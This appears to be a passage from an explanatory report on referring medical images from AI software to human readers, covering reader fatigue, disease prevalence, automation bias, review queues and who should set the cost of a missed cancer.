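Chow's extended rule treats the reader's error rate as a known number. In practice, the error rate depends on which cases the software refers, how many it refers, and what the reader sees alongside the image.

Cases that are hard for software tend to be hard for people too. Konuk and colleagues had about 14 doctors assess each ovarian ultrasound examination, and the doctors' error rate rose with the software's uncertainty. The best share of cases to refer to doctors was 40% with one uncertainty method and 5% with another.

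Radiologists' accuracy can change within a morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. With the costs in the earlier example and a sensitivity of 90%, this drop would raise the cut-off for reporting an image as normal from 0.60% to 0.85%.

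Mou and colleagues propose a network that tracks whether a reader's recent decisions were correct and refers fewer cases to that reader when their accuracy drops. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead count the cases a reader has already received. In one of their example curves, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% as the reader warms up, then falls towards 70%. Both methods beat ordinary learned referral, but in tests with simulated readers. Tracking recent decisions would be difficult in breast screening, where it can take years to learn that a reader missed a cancer.

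How common a disease is also affects how often readers miss it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work, where cancer was rare, than in that session. Referral makes disease more common in the reading list, which might help readers notice it.

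Referral can make disease much more common among the images a human reads. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three referral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods referred 10% of all X-rays to a human, they included 38–48% of those showing a collapsed lung. These would make up roughly 12–16% of the referred X-rays.

But a lopsided list can also make people miss more of the common class. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 volunteers to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The volunteers recognised 72% of smooth galaxies when half the pictures showed them, but only 62% when 90% did. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. With mammograms, by contrast, readers missed the rare class. The galaxy volunteers were not experts and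 were not reading X-rays, so the study by Evans and colleagues is the better guide for radiologists. Neither study supports using a reader's accuracy on ordinary lists to predict accuracy on referred cases, as CoDoC does.

The software's output can also mislead readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. The table shows how often their ratings were correct.

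| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a similar drop, from 78% to 28%, although the images the software got wrong may also have been harder for people. Readers may act on bad advice even when they interpret the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees who had categorized a breast image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong estimate in 19.4% of cases.

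Referral selects the images on which the software is most likely to be wrong, so readers should probably not see its answer before they give their own. CoDoC's results assume that readers work without seeing the software's answer, because the clinicians in its data had read the images that way.

### When referrals exceed capacity

Suppose a reader can review 100 images in an eight-hour day. If images arrive at random and take varying times to read, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from referral to result, in working days:

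average time = 1 / (daily capacity − daily referrals)

The average wait is about 9 minutes with 45 referrals a day and 48 minutes with 90, so doubling the referrals makes patients wait more than five times as long even though the reader can still keep up. If referrals double from 60 to 120 a day, the reader falls behind by 20 images a day. After four working weeks, 400 images are waiting, which is four days of work.

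The cost of a review therefore isn't fixed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of language models that can pass questions to human experts, makes the cost of referral depend on the length of the queue. If delay tripled the cost of each review, the 5% cut-off in the earlier example would rise to 9%. The higher cut-off keeps the queue short, but it also reduces human review after a scanner change has made the software less accurate.

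A department can avoid a queue by setting a daily limit on reviews and reviewing only the most doubtful images. The following example compares a limit of 200 images with a fixed threshold that refers any image with an error probability above 5%. The software receives 1,000 images a day and has a 20% chance of error on each doubtful image and a 1% chance on each of the others.

| Day | Doubtful images | Referrals, fixed threshold | Unreviewed errors, fixed threshold | Referrals, budget | Unreviewed errors, budget |
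|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 100 | 100 | 9 | 200 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 200 | 200 | 8 | 200 | 8 |
| After a scanner change | 400 | 400 | 6 | 200 | 46 |

On a quiet day, the budget uses 100 readings to catch one error, although catching an error justifies only 50. After the scanner change, the budget leaves 40 more errors unreviewed than the threshold does, and this doesn't show in the workload. The fixed threshold refers the right images, but if readers can manage only 250 a day, the backlog grows by 150 a day. The example also assumes that the software can still identify doubtful images after the change, an assumption that often failed in the retinal and thyroid studies.

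Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues set both a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases their system sends to the reader, for instance 55% and 65%. The upper limit protects readers from excess work, but the cases beyond it still need a decision. If the software decided them alone, disease could be missed because the department had too few readers. It is safer to keep the referral threshold fixed and treat any overflow as a reason to bring in more readers or investigate the software.

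### Who should set the price of a missed disease

Researchers disagree about who should make this choice. Dvijotham and colleagues leave it to health systems, and say that finding the right balance between accuracy and clinicians' time requires economic research and a detailed look at each hospital. Konuk and colleagues suggest that hospital administrators set the referral rate according to how many doctors are available. De Vries and colleagues prefer a national framework, whereas Vara's monitoring system sets the operating point for each site.

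A good argument for local control is that hospitals know what a reading costs them and how long their queues are. But if each hospital also decides how heavily to weigh a missed cancer, two women with identical mammograms could have different chances of a human reading because one lives near an understaffed hospital. A national weight would treat them alike, though it could not reflect every difference between patients. Companies know their software best, but they have a commercial interest in showing that it saves work.

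A department that doesn't state how many readings an error is worth still implies a number when it decides which images to review. In the budget example, after the scanner change, the department doesn't review images with a 20% chance of error. With a perfect reader, that makes sense only if an error is worth no more than five readings. A fixed weight in CoDoC also implies a trade-off, which changes with prevalence. With λ set to 0.5, one missed cancer counts as much as 99 false alarms at a prevalence of 1%, and as much as 199 if prevalence falls to 0.5%.

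A national screening programme could decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, after consulting patients and clinicians, and each hospital could supply the cost of its own readings. The company would then calculate the cut-offs from both. A hospital short of readers would still refer fewer images, but the programme could see how many more errors this caused and decide whether to pay for more staff.
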